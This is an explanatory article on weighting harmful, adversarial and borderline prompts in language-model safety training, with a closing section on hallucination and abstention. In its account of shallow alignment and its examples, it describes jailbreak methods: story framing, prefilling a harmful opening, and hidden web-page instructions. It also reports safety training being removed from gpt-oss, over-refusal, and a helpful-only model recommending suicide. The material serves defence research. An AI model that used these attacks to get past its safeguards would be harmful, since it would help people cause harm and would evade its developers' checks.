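# Weighting harmful and adversarial prompts in the safety training of language models

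## What does it mean to weight the prompts in safety training?

Safety training teaches a language model to decline requests that would help someone cause harm, while still answering the rest. The developer collects prompts (text inputs) that the model tends to handle badly, and supplies either better responses or a way of scoring the model's own. Nobody can train on every prompt that people might write, so the developer has to choose which ones to include and how much each counts. The prompt distribution sets how likely each prompt is to come up during training. A prompt's weight is the factor that sets how much it counts, and developers apply it either by drawing the prompt more often or by multiplying the model's error on it.

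Weighting matters because models fail on some kinds of harmful prompts more than others. A model may refuse almost every blunt request for something dangerous but comply when the same request is framed as a story. If blunt requests fill most of the training set, the average result looks good while training puts little emphasis on requests framed as stories. Giving these requests more weight may teach the model to refuse them, but it may also make the model refuse harmless requests from novelists.

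### From predicting text to refusing requests

A developer builds a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Training reduces a number called the loss, which is the sum of −log P(token | preceding tokens) over the text. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Pretraining produces a base model and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

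A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush and then drifts into internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which also went through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

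Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It uses the same next-token loss on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. For a harmful request, the response is usually a refusal or a safe partial answer.

Preference training shows the model two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a way to learn from such labels without reinforcement learning. Its loss for one prompt x is

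$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)$$

where y_c is the chosen response, y_r the rejected one, and s(y) measures how far training has raised the probability of a response y. In s(y), π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and π_ref is the same for a frozen earlier copy (the reference model). The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the reference. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Every pair enters this loss with equal weight unless the developer changes it.

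In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, which researchers call rollouts. A judge, often another model, scores each rollout, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) followed the openly documented model Olmo 3 7B through these stages, giving each version harmful requests and having a judge model label the answers. On the benchmark SORRY-Bench, 39.0% of the base model's answers were unsafe, compared with 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO raised the rate again, and the final model, after reinforcement learning, was at 3.9%. On another benchmark, AILuminate, the rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% for the final model. Nearly all of the safety gain therefore came with supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages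 reversed some of it. The stages differed in both data and method, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Three kinds of unaligned model

To measure what safety training does, researchers need a model without it. They use three quite different kinds of model for this, and call all of them "unaligned".

One is the base model, which has only been through pretraining. Another is the helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse any. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, which produces no helpful-only model along the way, so they have to build one separately. They do this because refusals hide what a model can do. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running a harmful influence campaign,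 the finished model refused, so only tests of the helpful-only version could show that the underlying ability fell well short of running such an operation autonomously.

The remaining kind is a model whose safety training was later undone. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made one from gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Wallace and colleagues call this model "helpful-only" too, so readers can't tell from the label alone how a model was made.

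When a developer uses an unaligned model to find out which prompts cause trouble and weights them accordingly, the choice of model matters, because failure rates from one unaligned model are a poor guide to another's. Latif and colleagues tested Olmo versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The one trained on general tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests, well above the base model, while the one trained on instruction following did so for 10.3%.

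### The weighted objective

Let x be a prompt, θ the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and ℓ(x; θ) the loss on that prompt, from whichever stage. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over prompts drawn from a distribution D. Weighted training minimises

$$L_w(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,w(x)\,\ell(x;\theta)\,\right]$$

where the symbol E stands for the average over draws from D and w(x) is the weight. It is convenient to scale the weights so that they average to one. More weight for some prompts then means less for others, and the formula describes ordinary training on a new distribution in which prompt x has probability w(x)D(x).

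Suppose a set of harmful prompts is 90% plain and 10% adversarial, meaning that somebody worded them to get past the model's training. The model fails on 1% of the plain prompts and 40% of the adversarial ones. If the developer wants the two groups to count equally, each plain prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each adversarial prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5.

| | Plain | Adversarial | Both |
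|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Failure rate | 1% | 40% | |
| Contribution to average failure | 0.9 points | 4.0 points | 4.9% |
| Weight for a 50/50 mix | 0.56 | 5 | |
| Contribution to weighted failure | 0.5 points | 20.0 points | 20.5% |

The model is the same in both averages. What has changed is which future model counts as an improvement. Imagine that further training brings adversarial failures down from 40% to 35% but lets plain failures rise from 1% to 2%. The unweighted average gets worse, going from 4.9% to 5.3%. The weighted one gets better, going from 20.5% to 18.5%. (Training works on the loss and not on the failure rate itself, which jumps between success and failure and gives no direction for small adjustments, but the same arithmetic applies.)

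Weighting only affects prompts that are in the training set. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) distinguish the average loss over a finite training set from the average over all the language a model might encounter, and attribute some simple failures to the gap between them. A model that refuses an elaborate, machine-optimised attack may comply when a user puts the request in the past tense or translates it into another language. If the training set contains no such prompts, they have a weight of zero, however the developer weights the rest.

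### Drawing a prompt more often, or multiplying its loss

Each training step moves the model's parameters a small distance against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Suppose there are N prompts with gradients g₁ to g_N, and the developer wants the first to count five times. Putting five copies of it in the set gives an average gradient of (5g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/(N + 4). Multiplying its loss by five gives (5g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N. These two gradients have the same direction, and a tiny change in step size makes up for the difference in length. When the weights average to one, as in the 50/50 example, the lengths are also the same.

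Individual steps still differ a good deal. With loss weights, an adversarial prompt is drawn one time in ten and produces a step five times the normal size, while with resampling it is drawn every other time and produces a normal step. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, derived the effect on the variance. If a group makes up a share f of the data and the developer wants it to count for a share a, its squared gradient is multiplied in the variance by a under resampling and by a²/f under loss weighting. In the 50/50 example, this coefficient is 0.5 for both groups under resampling, but 0.28 for the plain prompts and 2.5 for the adversarial ones under loss weighting.

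High gradient variance can change where training ends up. An and colleagues built a toy problem with a deeper and a shallower minimum, using data split 90/10 that had to be weighted as if it were split 40/60. The loss-weighted run started beside the deeper minimum and jumped to the shallower one within a few steps, while the resampled run stayed near the deeper one. Their larger experiments covered regression, classification and off-policy prediction, but not language models. Developers of language models usually average the gradient over a batch of prompts before each step, which reduces the variance under either method and should make the choice between them matter less. Resampling also shows the model the same few adversarial prompts repeatedly, so it may memorise them.

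The influence of loss weights can also fade during training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reported that this happened over repeated passes through the data in networks trained without regularization (measures that restrain the parameters). Safety fine-tuning tends to make few passes, so the weights may lose little of their influence there.

The two methods can cancel each other out. A developer who samples plain and adversarial prompts 50/50, but multiplies their losses by 1.8 and 0.2, is back at the original 90/10 objective. There can be a good reason to do this. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) shows that, with this kind of correction, variance is lowest when examples are sampled in proportion to the size of their gradients. The developer's objective therefore depends on both the mix of prompts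 in the training set and the loss weights.

### Attack success and over-refusal

A harmful prompt is a request that would help cause harm if the model fulfilled it, however the user words it, such as "How do I get into my neighbour's shed while she is away?" An adversarial prompt is worded or placed to make the model depart from its intended behaviour. For example, a user might ask for a play in which a burglar explains in practical detail how to get into the shed next door. A web page might also contain a hidden instruction to praise a certain shop, which an AI assistant encounters when it reads the page for a user. The hidden instruction is adversarial but not seriously harmful, although most adversarial prompts in safety training are also harmful.

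Borderline prompts are harmless but resemble harmful or adversarial ones. An example is "I've lost the key to my own shed. How do I get the padlock off?" *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a benchmark of such prompts and describes them as "lexically unsafe but semantically safe".

A model can err by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. The attack success rate (ASR) measures the first kind of error, as the share of attacks that obtain a harmful response. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the ASR depends on which harmful requests the testers draw, which judge decides whether an attack succeeded, and how the testers combine repeated attempts. The way attempts are combined can change the result greatly on its own. If a prompt succeeds on 40% of attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts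 succeeds is 99.4%. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, that chance is 9.6%.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and measuring it requires a separate set of prompts. XSTest, a common benchmark, contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) computes over-refusal on only the harmless prompts, since refusing the harmful ones is correct.

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%, and training on harmful prompts alone pushes a model toward that result. In early experiments for *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), reinforcement learning on only harmful prompts soon reached its maximum reward while the responses got shorter. Adding harmless prompts with a reward for helpfulness gave a better balance. In the weighted objective, D includes both kinds of prompt, so giving more weight to one leaves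 less for the other. The trade-off between ASR and over-refusal is not fixed, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model improved on its predecessors in both respects.

### What a weight might stand for

In the 50/50 example, each adversarial prompt counts nine times as much as a plain one. A developer could justify that factor by the frequency, harm or difficulty of adversarial prompts.

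Frequency is how often a prompt occurs in use. Adversarial prompts may be more common among real users than in the training set. OpenAI considers frequency in one of its measurements for GPT-5.5, which uses observed conversations to estimate what share of all the model's outputs would be unsafe. Hu and colleagues also favour prompts that are likely to occur in natural language, because they argue that a limited training budget should not go to improbable ones.

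Harm is how much damage a failure does. A rare request for help with a biological weapon may deserve more weight than a thousand requests for rude limericks, even if the model handles both equally well.

Difficulty is how likely the model is to fail on a prompt. Researchers can estimate it from the share of the model's rollouts that judges label harmful. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) argues for taking difficulty into account because a uniform average can neglect rare prompts with a high loss. OpenAI built its hardest safety tests for GPT-6 Astra around cases that earlier models had handled poorly, and warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

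These grounds can give the same prompt very different weights. The expected harm from a prompt is its frequency times the model's failure rate on it times the damage per failure. The failure rate already accounts for difficulty, so a developer who also weights by difficulty needs a further reason. One possible reason is that the model has more to learn from hard prompts. Another is that attackers repeat whatever works, so a hard prompt becomes common once somebody finds it.

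## Why does a model without safety training comply with harmful requests?

A language model can help someone cause harm without having learned any harmful aim. In pretraining text, answers tend to follow questions, so the model learns to continue a question about burglary in much the same way as one about bread. Training on instructions then strengthens this tendency. But base models also refuse a fair number of harmful requests before anyone has trained them to, so safety training builds on some existing refusal behavior.

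### The habit of answering

Question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange are a common source of pretraining text. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested how much a base model learns about following instructions from text like this. They deleted the instructions from standard instruction-response datasets and fine-tuned four base models on the responses alone. Human raters accepted between 87% and 97% of the replies from the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the dataset, compared with about 5% from the untuned version. The base model could evidently already relate a reply to a request, and mainly had to learn what sort of text to produce.

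Ordinary instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on requests and their answers, and its loss has no term for harm. Unless the developer includes refusals in the data, the training favours answering whatever the user asks. The Olmo version trained with reinforcement learning on general tasks directly after pretraining gave more unsafe answers than the base model, which is consistent with this account.

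An, Kim and Kim also added 100 to 500 refusals to one of their datasets, again without the requests. The refusals explained which policy they were based on. Models tuned on this data refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on requests and refusals together, so even before this tuning they could match a request to a description of what to refuse.

### The opening settles most of the response

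Each token in a response depends on the ones before it, so a model's chance of giving a harmful response to a prompt x is a sum over the possible openings c:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(\text{harmful} \mid x, c)$$

The first factor is how likely the model is to begin its response with the opening c, and the second is how likely the response is to be harmful after that opening. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) separated the two by writing the first words of the response and letting base models continue. They used 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the results.

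| Harmful responses | No opening supplied | "I cannot" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 16.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 8.7% | 1.0% |

Both models can carry on a refusal quite well. They just don't start one often enough.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, call the underlying tendency autoregressive consistency. They say a base model has this property on a set of responses if, for any small number ε, there is a position after which it always gives the response's next token a probability above 1 − ε. This means that once a response has begun one way, the model can predict the rest with near-certainty. They measured this on 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful answer. For both, the probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions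 and settled around 0.5. That is far below the near-certainty in the definition, though high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible.

The same tendency affects what safety training changes. If the model gives a token probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for that token is −(1 − p). A refusal's first word might have a probability of 0.02, which gives a derivative of size 0.98, while a later word with a probability of 0.99 gives one of size 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that under their definition, and with small enough training steps, supervised fine-tuning and DPO mainly change the early tokens and leave the rest close to the base model.

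The proof depends heavily on probabilities being close to 1. At the measured probability of 0.5, the derivative is still half its maximum, and a refusal can run to hundreds of tokens, so the derivatives for the later tokens could add up to a large total. Better evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The predictions differed most in the first few positions. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment and suggest two reasons for it. People who write training examples hardly ever write a response that begins to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so the judge has nothing to penalise later in the response.

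Shallow safety training can fail once a response has started harmfully. When Qi and colleagues supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models went from almost no harmful responses to more than 50% as the supplied text got longer. One remedy is to add training examples in which a response starts harmfully and then turns back to a refusal. Lyu and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. With 25 harmful tokens at the start of the response, the attack success rate was 3.8%, compared with 75.3% after fine-tuning on ordinary refusals. The rate was 18.4% when the harmful text came later in the response, which the training had not covered, and fell to 2.7% when such cases were added. A set of training prompts can therefore miss points in a response where the model has to start refusing, as well as kinds of requests.

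### How a prompt can bring out a rare behaviour

The opening depends on the prompt, and Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical account of how a prompt can change it. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the share of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. One can think of the components as different sources of training text, such as a forum where people trade insults and an encyclopedia. A prompt s changes the shares by Bayes' rule:

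$$\frac{\alpha'}{1-\alpha'} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

If the bad component P₋ is much more likely than the rest of the model to produce the prompt, its share rises from α to a larger value α′. With enough such text, the model as a whole behaves almost like P₋.

The theorem needs three assumptions. The bad component must have a share above zero. It must also be distinguishable, which means that each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of the ratio P₋/P₊ by more than some β on average, however long the text already is. Finally, it must behave badly after every prompt: on a scale from −1 to +1, its expected score never rises above some negative number γ. A prompt then exists that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

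$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If log(1/α) is 20, the bad component has a share of about two in a billion. With β at 10 and ε at 0.1, a prompt of between two and three sentences is enough. Because the required length depends on log(1/α), making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only log(1000)/β, or 0.7 sentences, if β stays the same. Training that lowers the failure rate on plain requests may therefore do little against adversarial ones.

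The theorem doesn't show that real models are built this way. Nobody knows how to extract the components from a model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins, with a chat model as P₊ and a copy fine-tuned towards bad behaviour as P₋. They tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, but not compliance with harmful requests. The prompt in the proof is sampled from the bad component, which gives little indication of how often an ordinary user would write something similar. The proof also doesn't settle whether training could remove that component altogether.

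Wolf and colleagues focused mainly on safety-trained models, since little prompting is needed to make a base model behave badly. They also repeated the experiment on a pretrained model and got a β about five times smaller than for the chat version. They conjecture from this that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

### Base models already refuse

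Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found an early sign that pretraining teaches a model more than compliance with harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they studied 13 open chat models and traced refusal in each to one direction in its activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The same direction was already active on harmful prompts in the base versions, which had only been pretrained. This suggested that safety tuning repurposes an existing signal, though Arditi and colleagues still assumed that base models don't refuse.

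Later that year, Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption on three small base models in *Base LLMs refuse too*. They gave each model 100 harmful instructions and counted the responses that began with a common refusal phrase. On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random. Adding the refusal direction to a base model's activations raised its refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88%.

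Some of these refusals probably come from training data shaped by other AI systems or by developers. Text written by ChatGPT has spread across the web since late 2022, and the developers of recent base models often filter their data for safety or add synthetic instructions. But LLaMA 1 7B was trained on text that predates ChatGPT and still refused 48% of the harmful requests, so these influences can't be the whole explanation. Its refusals were short and blunt, and when Kissane and colleagues artificially strengthened them, the model often said that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help. Counting refusals by their opening phrases includes these replies too, so the 48% only loosely measures how often a base model declines because a request is harmful. The other 52% includes nonsense as well as compliance.

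A base model's refusal rate can depend heavily on how the prompt presents the assistant. In a further test described in the discussion under the post, the older base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when plain labels marked the user and the assistant. It refused all of them, though often clumsily, when an introduction described the assistant as helpful and polite. One commenter remarked that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples in a "henchman" than in an "assistant". The mixture account predicts roughly this pattern, because the introduction would raise the share of text in which assistants refuse requests.

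Small changes to the opening of a response can greatly affect how often a base model complies with harmful requests. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, gave the base version of Olmo 3 7B 200 unsafe prompts and supplied the first tokens of each response. Trivial differences between openings changed the share of harmful responses from 0.2% to 42.4%. They trace such effects to associations in the training data, which they showed directly for mathematics. When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of the data and retrained the model, opening a response with "Chicken" raised its score on a mathematics test from 2.4% to 37.2%. They did not run the same experiment for refusals, so the explanation is less certain for those.

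### What the pretraining data can change

A developer can also make refusal more common before safety training begins. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness. They rewrote harmful passages to explain the dangers, turned the worst ones into dialogues in which an assistant refuses, added moral lessons based on those dialogues, and tagged unsafe text with a special marker. They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on this data. On harmful prompts written as unfinished text, the attack success rate (ASR) was 44% for a standard base model and 11% for theirs.

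Safety tuning then brought both models to similarly low attack success rates (ASR), but the difference reappeared after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. The standard model's ASR nearly quadrupled, while the other model's rose only slightly. The mathematics data contained nothing harmful, so practice at answering was apparently enough to weaken the refusals.

Removing harmful text alone works less well. When Maini and colleagues kept only the safest data, the attack success rate after the mathematics stage rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding rewritten passages brought it down to 33.6%, refusal dialogues to 25.1% and moral lessons to 20.0%. They suggest that a model never trained on harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

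Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Safe Data* that a model can comply with harmful requests without having trained on harmful examples. They invented a small world of drugs and effects and trained models from scratch on descriptions of it. Text naming a drug's effects counted as safe, even when an effect was dangerous, because patients need to know about side effects. Text naming a drug that would produce a given dangerous effect counted as harmful. They removed all the harmful text but kept text naming drugs that produce safe effects, so the models could still learn to go from an effect to a drug. After safety tuning, the models refused direct requests for a drug that would cause harm, but 30.6% of attacks succeeded when the researchers supplied the opening of the response, and 43.2% succeeded after fine-tuning on harmless data.

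Removing every mention of dangerous effects brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. These were tiny models in an artificial world, so the percentages may not carry over to large models, though the mechanism probably will, because large models also need general knowledge and the ability to recombine it to be useful.

### Compliance without malice

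Helpful-only models let researchers test whether a model that answers harmful requests also behaves maliciously more broadly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the fine-tuning data, then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering every query. The researchers asked it 44 questions that might draw out malicious behaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 7% of its responses counted as misaligned, all within a few narrow areas. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on bad advice about subjects such as car maintenance, it gave malicious answers to a wide range of questions.

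So a model can comply with harmful requests and still be largely benign when nobody asks for harm. The 7% is not trivial, though, because in around half of those cases a user had asked for ordinary help with a problem in their life and the model recommended suicide. The researchers think that training the model to answer dangerous requests also affected how it answered harmless ones. Much like base models, a helpful-only version of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, still refused requests in some domains, although its training included no safety data.

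### Which prompts carry the information

Safety training mostly has to change when a model refuses, since the model is already able to refuse. It learns most from prompts that it should refuse but doesn't. Suppose a model begins its response to a blunt request with a refusal 99% of the time, but only 5% of the time when the same request is written as a story. If the refusal's opening is a single token, the derivative from earlier has a size of 0.01 for the blunt request and 0.95 for the story. Training on another thousand blunt requests would change little, and giving stories more weight concentrates the training on requests that the model still fails to refuse.

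A base model's failures are an unreliable guide to which prompts need extra weight in safety training. Many disappear after modest tuning, as most of Olmo's did in supervised fine-tuning, and others depend on how the tester labels the speakers. Prompts that still get a harmful response after some safety tuning are better candidates.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that an apologetic opening triggered the Olmo base model to refuse both unsafe requests and harmless ones, including a question about how to stop a Python program. Training that only makes such openings more likely would lower the attack success rate but raise over-refusal. To learn which requests to refuse, the model also needs training on borderline prompts that it wrongly refuses.

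## Why do models invent answers about events they never saw, and which prompts correct it?

A model that habitually answers questions will also answer ones it has no information about. If a user asks who won an election held after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, the model may invent a winner, a margin and a turnout. Researchers call this kind of plausible falsehood a hallucination. The better response is abstention, which means saying that it does not or cannot know the answer.

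Instructions alone don't reliably make models abstain when they don't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers attribute such errors to the statistics of pretraining and to the way developers grade models afterwards.

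### From classifying statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They assume that the training text contains only valid statements, so the model can't be copying mistakes from it. They then compare writing valid statements with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In this task, half of the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from E.

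Any language model can serve as a classifier on this test. One labels a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of test statements that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and err is the probability that the model generates an error, then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

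The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability the model gives to all the statements labelled "valid" and the probability the training distribution gives them.

If the classifier accepts a share a of the errors, the model generates one of those errors with a probability of at least a, because each has a probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier also rejects a share r of the valid text, the model must put a probability within δ of r on rejected statements. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since each rejected statement has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest falls on errors. The model therefore generates errors with a probability of at least a + r, less |V|/|E| and δ. The sum a + r is twice the classifier's error rate, because errors and valid text each make up half of the test.

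The bound is only useful if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the loss's derivative with respect to a factor that scales the probabilities of all the accepted statements together. If δ were large, such a rescaling would lower the loss, and training would normally have made that change already. A badly calibrated model can avoid hallucinating despite the bound. For example, a model that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it models the training text poorly.

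### Facts that occur once and events that never occur

Classification is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell from examples, but other people's birthdays don't help it work out a missing one. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, the share of the training examples whose fact occurs exactly once. With N examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

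$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. For a birthday in a fixed format, it is 364. If 20% of 100 million examples are singletons, the corrections come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model errs at least 18% of the time. With only a million examples, the last correction grows to almost 12 points and the guarantee is much weaker.

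Facts that appear only once in the training text help predict a model's errors on facts that never appear there. The reasoning uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a sample appeared only once, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the next birthday somebody asks about is not in the sample. The model can only guess at a missing birthday, and a calibrated model does guess, because it outputs "I don't know" only about as often as that answer appears in the training text.

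Events after the cutoff never appear in the training text, and the theorem applies to them only in part. It covers facts that are missing by chance, when questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training, whereas later events are missing systematically. Even if every fact in the training text appeared a thousand times, making the singleton rate zero, the model would still have no information about next year's election. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of distribution shift among the causes of error but don't derive a separate bound for it.

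The general inequality still holds for later events, but it no longer implies that the model must make errors. The classifier has nothing to learn from, so it does about as well as chance, and 2·err_iiv is close to 1. But pretraining keeps δ small only on the distribution it trains on. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question about later events makes no errors and has a δ of about 1, which cancels the 2·err_iiv term. A model therefore doesn't have to invent later events, but pretraining gives it little practice in declining to, probably because news writers report who won and seldom write that they don't know.

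### Why grading favours a guess

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score (0.01) than abstaining (0). Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked score this way, so a developer who tunes a model to do well on them is also tuning it to guess.

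They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, with abstention still scoring zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). A model with a confidence of 0.4 that answers anyway can expect 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points and should abstain.

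| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The same scoring can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. In early experiments reported in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with either the no-penalty score or a rescaled version of the penalty score. They then graded both models, with penalties, on trivia questions. The model trained with penalties averaged 0.03 and the other averaged −0.13, while a model that never answered would have scored zero. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, both models scored lower than they would have by never answering.

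### Building prompts that call for "I don't know"

A developer first has to decide which questions a model should decline to answer. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sorted the refusals in public fine-tuning data into 16 categories under two headings. "Should not" refusals concern matters such as illegal acts, privacy and dangerous information. "Cannot" refusals happen because the model lacks, for example, a skill, a way of producing images, or information. The researchers distinguish four ways information can be missing, and one request can fall under several.

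| What is missing | Example | What would make it answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the cutoff | Who won last month's election? | Newer training text or a web search |
| Something nobody knows | Will this coin land heads tomorrow? | Waiting |
| A fact absent from the training text | What did the village council decide in 1843? | A visit to the archive |
| Context from the user | Why does my program crash? | The program's code |

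News articles are a convenient source of training questions about events after the cutoff. In an early example, *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) used a large Llama 3 model to write questions from articles published before and after the cutoff. About 2,000 questions concerned later events or left the time unclear, and each was paired with a refusal. About 2,000 contrast questions gave the date of an event before the cutoff and came with an answer. Because the two sets look alike, a model can't do well by refusing every question that sounds like news.

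The contrast questions were needed to keep refusals from spreading to other kinds of request. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Llama 3 model on the refusals alone, it began to refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. It also refused about 50% of other requests that deserve refusal, such as those with a false premise, up from about 40%. As few as 200 refusals caused some of this spillover. With one contrast question for every refusal, neither rate rose. On a broader dataset, even one contrast question for every ten refusals reduced wrongful refusals from 31.8% to 18.2%.

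Preference training can use the same contrast within each pair of responses. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, made up events for 2030 to 2035, such as typhoons and World Cups, and used DPO to teach them to three small models. For questions about the facts being taught, the preferred response was the right answer, and the rejected one might be an invented answer, an outdated one or an unnecessary "I don't know". For questions about unknown events or overly specific details, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane, the preferred response was an abstention and the rejected one was an invented answer. The final mix was 30% pairs about the new facts, 20% pairs that favoured abstention and 50% general preference data.

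Zheng and colleagues tested abstention on 258 unanswerable questions about these and neighbouring events.

| Abstained on unanswerable questions | Before training | Event data only | With general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
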